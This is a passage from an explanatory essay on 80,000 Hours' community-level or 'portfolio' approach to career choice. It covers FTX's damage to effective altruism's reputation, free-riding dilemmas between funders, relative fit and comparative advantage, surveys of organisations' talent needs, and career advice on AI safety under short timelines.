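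Shared infrastructure has the same problem. 80,000 Hours set up a job board in 2017, when the community had become too large for word of mouth to spread news of vacancies. Nobody would build a job board just to find themselves a job, but a service that makes 1,000 people 1% more effective adds as much as ten more people would. Members who care about one another's success therefore have more reason than self-interested people to provide such services.

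A community's size usually makes little difference to how carefully a member should guard its reputation. In a group of 1,000, a controversial act affects ten times as many people as in a group of 100, but each member also makes up a tenth as much of the group. Todd makes an exception for bad news that spreads widely, because people remember a shocking story even if it is unrepresentative. He thought a major scandal was perhaps the most likely way for effective altruism to suffer a serious setback.

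### FTX

He wrote that warning in 2017. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and a jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. Bankman-Fried was the most famous person earning to give and a large funder of effective altruist projects. In *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism*, Schliesser (2024) mentions two attacks on the whole movement that appeared around the time of the sentencing. Leif Wenar, the philosopher who objected to the claim about bed nets, wrote one of them, with a subtitle about putting Bankman-Fried's "ruinous philosophy on trial". As Todd had feared, people judged the movement by one member, although it is too early to call the damage permanent.

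Todd's norms offer limited protection against this kind of fraud. Players using tit for tat can punish only the defections they notice. Someone who cheats his customers while giving generously to other effective altruists may have an excellent reputation among them. Todd did mention fraudsters who exploit a community's trust, and he noted that praise can spread as unreliably as criticism. But his main test of whether someone deserves help is how cooperative they have been, and a large donor passes it easily. Professional investors trusted Bankman-Fried too, so the episode doesn't show that effective altruists are unusually gullible.

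It does show the risk of depending on one donor. An episode of Garrett Baker's *Effective Altruism Forum Podcast* covering the second half of November 2022 listed emergency help for people in the community. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, was inviting applications from grantees who had lost funding, and others were offering small grants and peer support. Todd's essay now says that Coefficient Giving provides most of the money given in the name of effective altruism, and that more diverse funding would be better.

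### Free-riding on outsiders

Most of Todd's advice is about how members of the community treat one another. A post on effective altruism and free riding argued that effective altruists cooperate with one another but defect against everyone else. The post won first place in the Centre for Effective Altruism's monthly prize for posts on its online forum (*EA Forum Prize winners for March 2020*).

In the critic's example, two funders have $1,000 each. One is a utilitarian who values AI safety research 1.5 times as much as work on climate change. The other is an environmentalist who values conservation 1.5 times as much as climate work. Neither places any value on the other's favourite cause. Each gets 1,500 units of value if they both fund their own favourites, but 2,000 if they both fund climate work.

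But neither wants to be the only one who switches. If the environmentalist funds climate work and the utilitarian doesn't, the utilitarian gets 1,500 from AI safety and another 1,000 from the climate work, while the environmentalist gets only 1,000. So two unselfish people can face a prisoner's dilemma just because they disagree about what matters most. The critic thinks that following the advice to look for neglected problems amounts to defecting, because effective altruists see that others are already paying for climate work and spend their own money elsewhere.

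More generally, suppose *n* funders each have a budget *B*. Each values a dollar for the shared cause at 1, a dollar for their own cause at *k*, and a dollar for anyone else's cause at 0. Each gets *kB* from working separately and *nB* from pooling, so pooling is better only if *k* is less than *n*. But a funder who leaves the pool while the others stay gets *kB* + (*n* − 1)*B*, which is more than *nB* whenever *k* is greater than 1. The funders therefore face a dilemma when *k* is between 1 and *n*. With three funders, budgets of $1,000 and *k* = 1.5, pooling raises each funder's payoff from 1,500 to 3,000, a gain of 100%. The post gives the gain as 50%, which is the increase from 2,000 to 3,000.

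In the comments, Todd objected that effective altruists often think their top cause is much more than 1.5 times as good as the next. He counted roughly four schools of donors within the movement. If each school thinks its own cause is ten times as good as the shared one, it should work alone, because it would expect 10 units of good per dollar that way and only 4 by pooling.

That answers the critic when there are four funders, but far more than ten people care about climate change. *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, uses an example to show how much numbers matter. A million people each value a private project a thousand times as much as a shared one. If they all switch to the shared project, each gets a thousand times as much value as before.

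Getting altruists to switch is difficult. Forethought expects social pressure to work best in groups of hundreds or thousands, and it found the free-rider problem surprisingly hard to solve with voluntary contracts. Governments have solved it by taxing people. So the more strongly people prefer their own causes, the larger the pool has to be, and the less it can rely on the informal norms that Todd recommends.

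The condition also changes if funders care about one another's causes. If each values a dollar for another funder's cause at *v*, pooling is worthwhile only if *k* + (*n* − 1)*v* is less than *n*. The gain from pooling is therefore smaller when *v* is positive and larger when it is negative. Donors on opposite sides of the abortion debate, for example, value each other's spending negatively, and their donations may cancel out. The critic thinks negative values are common once funders pay for persuasion. The environmentalist may not mind AI safety research, but will mind a campaign to draw donors away from conservation.

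Another commenter asked who would return the favour if effective altruists gave more to climate work, since the climate movement can't collectively decide to help them. The critic conceded that such reciprocity was unlikely and that free-riding may be the right choice if everyone else does it. The critic worried more that other people would copy the method and existing cooperation would break down, but offered no evidence that this was happening.

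Looking for neglected problems is free-riding only if the donors who fund other problems would rather have had help with those. If climate donors would themselves be glad to see the next dollar go to AI safety, giving it there is a sensible division of labour.

Todd also replied on behalf of 80,000 Hours, which already advised readers to consider how others would respond, compromise with other value systems and avoid causing harm. He conceded that coordination "gets wedged in as an 'advanced' consideration", and that it might be better to start from cooperation and reframe everything else. One could ask how the whole world would ideally divide its efforts, taking everyone's values into account, and then work on whatever falls furthest short of that ideal. He suspected this would lead to much the same priorities as before, particularly if the values of animals and future generations counted.

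The critic answered that animals and future people control no resources, so nobody can gain by trading with them. They affect the bargain only through living people who care about them, and the critic doubted that most people share effective altruists' priorities. Todd replied that Americans would pay about $1.5 trillion to lower the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, judging by the value they put on their own lives. That is a good reason to think they want the risk reduced, but they might still prefer that effective altruists work on climate change instead.

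## What did the idea change in career advice, including advice on AI safety?

The main change was in where the reasoning starts. A single-player thinker predicts what everyone else will do, then looks for the best job that nobody has taken. In what 80,000 Hours calls the portfolio approach, a name it took from the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, you start with the whole community and work down to yourself:

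1. List the best opportunities open to the community, meaning everything above its bar for what is worth doing.
2. Work out which division of people among those opportunities would do the most good.
3. Ask what you can do over the coming years to move the community towards that division.

Nobody can do the second step properly, because it would require knowing how good everyone would be at every job, and many people wouldn't switch jobs anyway. 80,000 Hours thinks the real community is somewhere between one where everyone else's plans are fixed and one where everyone would switch to any job above the bar, so it offers rules of thumb.

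Suppose you could either work as a software engineer and donate $50,000 a year, or do operations work at a charity, such as hiring and accounting. Another member of the effective altruism community could do the operations job equally well, or work in finance and donate $100,000 a year. If you take the operations job and they go into finance, the charity gets the same work and the community donates $100,000 a year instead of $50,000. The operations job is therefore the better choice for you, even if you'd be a better engineer than operations manager.

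### Two more factors

80,000 Hours had told readers to compare careers by the role's potential impact, the career capital they would gain, and their personal fit (how productive they would be compared with the people who usually do the job). The essay added relative fit (how good they would be compared with other members of the community) and their contribution to community capital.

A month before the essay, in its article on comparative advantage, 80,000 Hours had suggested a formula that it called very rough:

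Long-term impact = (career capital + role impact) × (personal fit + relative fit)

The formula doesn't include contribution to community capital. Relative fit can change which option scores higher. Suppose research and operations both score 10 in the first bracket, and your personal fit is 1.5 for research and 1 for operations. Because the community already has many researchers, your relative fit is 0.5 for research and 1.2 for operations. Research scores higher on personal fit alone, by 15 to 10, but operations scores higher when relative fit is added, by 22 to 20.

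But 80,000 Hours also says the weight on relative fit should depend on how responsive the community is and how much you can find out about it, and nobody has measured the right weight. If you give relative fit half weight, research again scores higher, by 17.5 to 16.

The formula can also mislead in 80,000 Hours' own example of Carlie and Dave. Dave compares better with Carlie in outreach than in research, so both kinds of fit favor outreach for him. But the pair do more good with him in research. The formula gives the right answer only if Dave raises his estimate of research's impact because Carlie already has outreach covered. The formula is more useful as a list of things to consider than as a calculation.

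### Specialists, explorers and operations staff

Someone who plans alone has a reason to keep their options open so they can fill whatever role the community is missing. If everyone does this, the community ends up with many consultants and few experts. 80,000 Hours admits that it contributed to the problem by promoting "flexible career capital", which led people into prestigious generalist jobs.

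Its main example of multiplayer thinking is Greg Lewis, a doctor who researched how many lives doctors save and decided that treating patients wasn't how he could do the most good. Todd said in his 2017 talk that Lewis thought AI might be a higher priority in general. Single-player reasoning could have led him to retrain in machine learning or earn to give. Instead, he took a master's in public health and went on to work on biological risks such as pandemics. One of his reasons, among several, was that few other researchers in the community were doctors.

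80,000 Hours thinks community members should go "one or two more steps" towards specialising, perhaps by spending several more years learning a skill. This would be a waste if the community could easily recruit people who already had the skill. But in some fields, such as policy, 80,000 Hours found few specialists who shared the community's outlook, and newcomers could take years to become trusted members.

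The case for exploring depends more directly on the size of the community. If you discover an important problem, thousands of other people can work on it too, so the discovery is worth more than if only you could. 80,000 Hours suggested spending 5–30% of the community's resources on research and trying new approaches. With 3,000 dedicated members, that would mean 150 to 900 full-time explorers, and it guessed the real number was lower. It also warned that there might not be enough people who would be good at the work.

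Analytical people often assume they should do research, though some of them would contribute more in operations. Todd mentioned Kyle, who became the philosopher Nick Bostrom's assistant because he thought that saving Bostrom time would allow more research and outreach. Contrary to a common view, Todd thought outsiders could not do such jobs just as well, because operations staff make many small decisions that require a good understanding of the organisation's aims. Still, 80,000 Hours thought that the need for researchers might be even greater, and that anyone with a real chance of succeeding at research should therefore try it.

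A person with high earning power shouldn't necessarily earn to give. Some people in direct work could have donated over $500,000 a year, so someone who could donate $200,000 might still have a comparative advantage in direct work. 80,000 Hours still recommended earning to give to people who would be less good at direct work or had struggled to find it.

These comparisons are easy to get wrong because people compare themselves with their friends. If your friends are unusually good at something, you may think you have nothing special to offer, even though the skill is rare in the wider community.

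### How far to spread out

80,000 Hours also guessed how the community should divide itself among problems if everybody agreed about priorities:

| Area | Share |
|---|---|
| The most effective area | 40% |
| The next one or two areas | 23% |
| Research into global priorities | 12% |
| Neglected areas that might become top priorities | 15% |
| Areas with a high probability of success | 10% |

These figures are a judgement, not the result of a model or survey. 80,000 Hours says they could easily change by 10 points or more, which is enough to eliminate the last row. It also assumes that each area can absorb similar amounts of people and money.

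The reasons for spreading people across problems are more certain than the figures. The first $10 million spent on a problem will probably achieve more than the eleventh $10 million, so at some point the next person can do more good by working on the second-best problem. Working in several areas also produces information, builds expertise that the community may need later, and helps members who disagree to compromise. Visible successes in global health or against factory farming can improve the community's reputation.

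Even if the table were exactly right, the next person's choice should depend on where the community falls furthest short of it. If only 20% of members work on the top problem, nearly all newcomers might be right to join them for a while, even though the table assigns 60% of people to other areas.

Members also have to agree roughly on the top problem. For 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018), 37 leaders answered at least some questions about the community's needs. The median leader thought a fund for the long-term future was about 33 times as cost-effective as one for global health and development. In a survey of 1,450 community members the year before, 41% named poverty reduction as their top priority. The leaders may have thought harder about the question, but 80,000 Hours acknowledged that the leaders might also have followed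 intellectual fashion or hired people who agreed with them. Two people who follow the three steps carefully could therefore try to move the community in opposite directions.

### What is a new employee worth?

To compare direct work with earning to give, 80,000 Hours surveyed 16 organisations in August 2016 for *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of?* (2017). It asked how much they would need in donations to be indifferent between hiring and not hiring their latest recruit. The 12 answers had a median of $307,000 and an average of $505,000, which a few very high figures pulled up.

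Todd almost certainly showed these figures in his 2017 talk, when he said 12 organisations had answered such a question the previous summer. He thought the figures suggested that the recruits were doing more good than they could by earning to give, since most people couldn't donate that much. He also warned that the organisations might be "biased upwards".

The question also hadn't specified whether the donations were annual or one-off. So in March 2017, 80,000 Hours calculated a lower bound by dividing the answers by four, the number of years it thought someone in their late twenties typically stays in a job. This gave a range of $77,000 to $307,000 for the median and $126,000 to $505,000 for the average. At the bottom of the range, some people in well-paid jobs could donate as much as their work was worth to an employer.

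In the 2018 survey, organisations were usually willing to give up several hundred thousand dollars to have the right junior person available three years earlier, and over a million for the right senior person. The questions had changed, so the larger amounts don't show that the value of staff had risen.

Neither survey quite measures what an applicant needs to know. The 2016 question compares hiring a recruit with hiring no one, so it leaves out the runner-up. 80,000 Hours advised applicants to ask hiring managers how good the other candidates were and what those candidates would do if they didn't get the job, though few managers could answer the second question with much confidence.

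### Apply and let the employer compare

Ben West thinks most applicants shouldn't attempt this comparison. In *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at*, he describes people who decided against working at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Someone might, for example, be the best in the world at optimising their company's obscure database and conclude that their comparative advantage is to stay there. West replies that they have considered the supply of skills but not the demand. The world may need a mediocre graphic designer at an effective altruist organisation more than a superb database optimiser.

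An applicant rarely knows who else is available, but a hiring manager can see the applications. West therefore tells people to apply, and to let the employer know if they'd be happy for it to choose someone better. He accepts that thinking about comparative advantage helps when you and a friend are the only candidates for the same two jobs, but he finds that it misleads people more often than it helps them.

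His advice is easier to follow than the portfolio approach, and 80,000 Hours had already recommended talking to employers. But a hiring manager can compare candidates only for her own vacancy. She may not know that the best candidate would be even more useful elsewhere, and she wants to fill the post well. So applying gives you good evidence about whether you should get a particular job, but less about where you should work.

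### The trouble with "talent gaps"

80,000 Hours had also been telling readers that many organisations were short of talent, not money. Some job seekers took this to mean that talented people would find work easily. According to *The career and the community* (2019), this message misled recent graduates in particular, who had few on-the-job skills, couldn't find jobs at effective altruist organisations and became disillusioned with the movement.

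Todd had tried to clear this up in November 2018 in 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’*, which conceded that the organisation was partly to blame for the confusion. He explained that fields usually lack people with specific skills, and that a post may be hard to fill because few people have them. If an employer normally accepts 1–10% of applicants and becomes three times keener to hire, it still rejects at least 70%. Organisations valued their recent recruits highly but didn't necessarily want many more, since hiring takes time and carries risks. Todd also pointed readers to jobs in government, universities and companies, and urged them to have a backup plan.

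A shortage can disappear before someone has finished training to fill it. In 2016, seven of the 16 organisations wanted web developers. Two years later, none of the leaders listed web development as a skill that effective altruism as a whole would need more of. Todd had also seen jobs that were once hard to fill attract so many good applicants that employers couldn't choose between the best ones.

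Public lists of shortages can create a coordination problem. If a hundred people read that ten jobs are hard to fill and all start training for them, most will not get one, even though each responded sensibly to the list. To choose well, they would also need to know how many others were responding.

### Advice on AI safety

80,000 Hours' essay refers readers to a talk by Cotton-Barratt for the portfolio approach to AI safety. The essay itself adds that someone who works on AI safety may belong to both the effective altruism community and the AI safety community, and should compare themselves with the members of both. It suggests weighting each community by how far you share its aims and how much it responds to you. The two comparisons can give different answers. A machine learning engineer might have a skill that is rare among effective altruists but common among people applying for AI safety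 jobs.

In his 2018 clarification, Todd said the field lacked operations staff, machine learning researchers who understood safety, people who could do strategy and policy research on poorly defined questions, and people with the experience to take influential government posts. He wanted specific profiles like these to replace general talk about talent.

The clearest evidence that the essay influenced later advice is in the previous edition of 80,000 Hours' career guide. Its chapter *One of the most powerful ways to improve your career*, still online in November 2025, recommended joining a community, told Lewis's story, explained why members might specialise or explore, and linked to the essay. Much of this had already appeared in Todd's 2017 talk, so some of the ideas the essay passed on were not new.

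The 2026 edition of *80,000 Hours* gives less prominence to communities and relative fit. *80,000 Hours is coming to bookstores in May* (Bella and 80000_Hours, 2026) lists the book's chapters, which end with "How to Network" and include none on communities. The chapter on fit, *How to find the right career for you*, compares you with the typical person in a field and doesn't mention relative fit. It says that if you have several promising options and can't tell which is best, you should usually pick the one that suits you best. But 80,000 Hours hasn't abandoned the idea of comparative advantage. In July 2026, its page on personal fit still had the article on comparative advantage as the selected highlight.

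Evidence in the new chapter is a good reason to be modest about relative fit, although the chapter doesn't make that connection. Even structured interviews, the best of the hiring methods it reviews, have a correlation of only 0.42 with job performance, which accounts for about 18% of the variation in performance. If employers find it this hard to predict how well one person will do one job, an applicant will find it harder still to predict how several people would do in several jobs. The chapter suggests applying widely and seeing what you get offered. This resembles West's advice, but it may not have come from him.

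### A community that mostly works on AI

In *Why read this guide?*, the introduction to 80,000 Hours' new guide, Todd writes that the organisation is now "mostly focused on AI", though the guide covers other problems too. This is compatible with putting 40% of people into the top area, because that figure was for the whole community, and one organisation can specialise while others cover the rest. The essay says that 80,000 Hours would welcome alternative providers of career advice. The number of alternatives matters because 80,000 Hours' choice of focus affects how the community divides itself. Bella and 80000_Hours cite a survey in which the organisation was the biggest single entry point into effective altruism.

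Todd now also encourages people to spread out across different problems within AI. In a May interview with podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi (2026), he said that the loss of human control over AI was probably still among the most important and neglected risks. But he also wanted people to work on concentration of power, engineered pandemics and the possible sentience of AI systems. Many jobs in these areas don't require technical training.

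When 80,000 Hours asked organisations it considers impactful what staff they most lacked, many named operations staff, who handle work such as management, accounting, recruitment and finding offices. Todd also named communications and policy, and said more technical researchers would still be great. He gave no figures, and such surveys tend to be small. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey* drew on answers from 25 people who attended a meeting of effective altruist leaders, and a shorter version sent to other organisations got only seven responses. But the demand for operations staff has lasted since at least 2018, longer than the demand for web developers.

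Replaceability is harder to reason about for jobs at companies that build advanced AI. If a safety researcher turns one down, it may go to someone equally skilled who would otherwise do safety research elsewhere. By Todd's formula, taking the job frees that person for the other work. If the other candidate cares little about safety, freeing them does less good, but having the safety researcher in the job does more. And if the job speeds up dangerous work, the researcher has to count any harm that wouldn't have happened without her.

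### How long should you train?

Specialising becomes riskier if there may be little time left to use the skill. Todd told Qureshi that some forecasters he respected saw about a 10% chance that AI would begin to automate AI research in 2026. Jack Clark of Anthropic, an AI company, put the chance at 60% by the end of 2028.

Suppose someone can either start working now or train for five years and then do twice as much good per year. If their work matters only for the next *T* years, they achieve *T* units of good by starting now and 2(*T* − 5) by training first, so training is better only if *T* is more than 10. If *T* is 30, they achieve 50 units by training instead of 30, but if *T* is 4, they achieve nothing by training.

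Todd emphasised faster routes in the interview, but he didn't reject long training. He said that even people without a background in AI could move into AI-related operations, communications or policy jobs within a couple of months. The guide still advises against simply keeping your options open. Bella and 80000_Hours say that short timelines are possible but not certain.

Todd described three scenarios, in which AI takes anything from a couple of years to a few decades to outperform people at most tasks, and said that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest. A senior official who can influence policy now is relatively well placed to prepare for AI that arrives soon, while a new graduate who may have much more influence in ten years is relatively well placed to prepare for AI that takes longer. The 2018 essay similarly recommended that some members aim for immediate results while others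 build skills for later.
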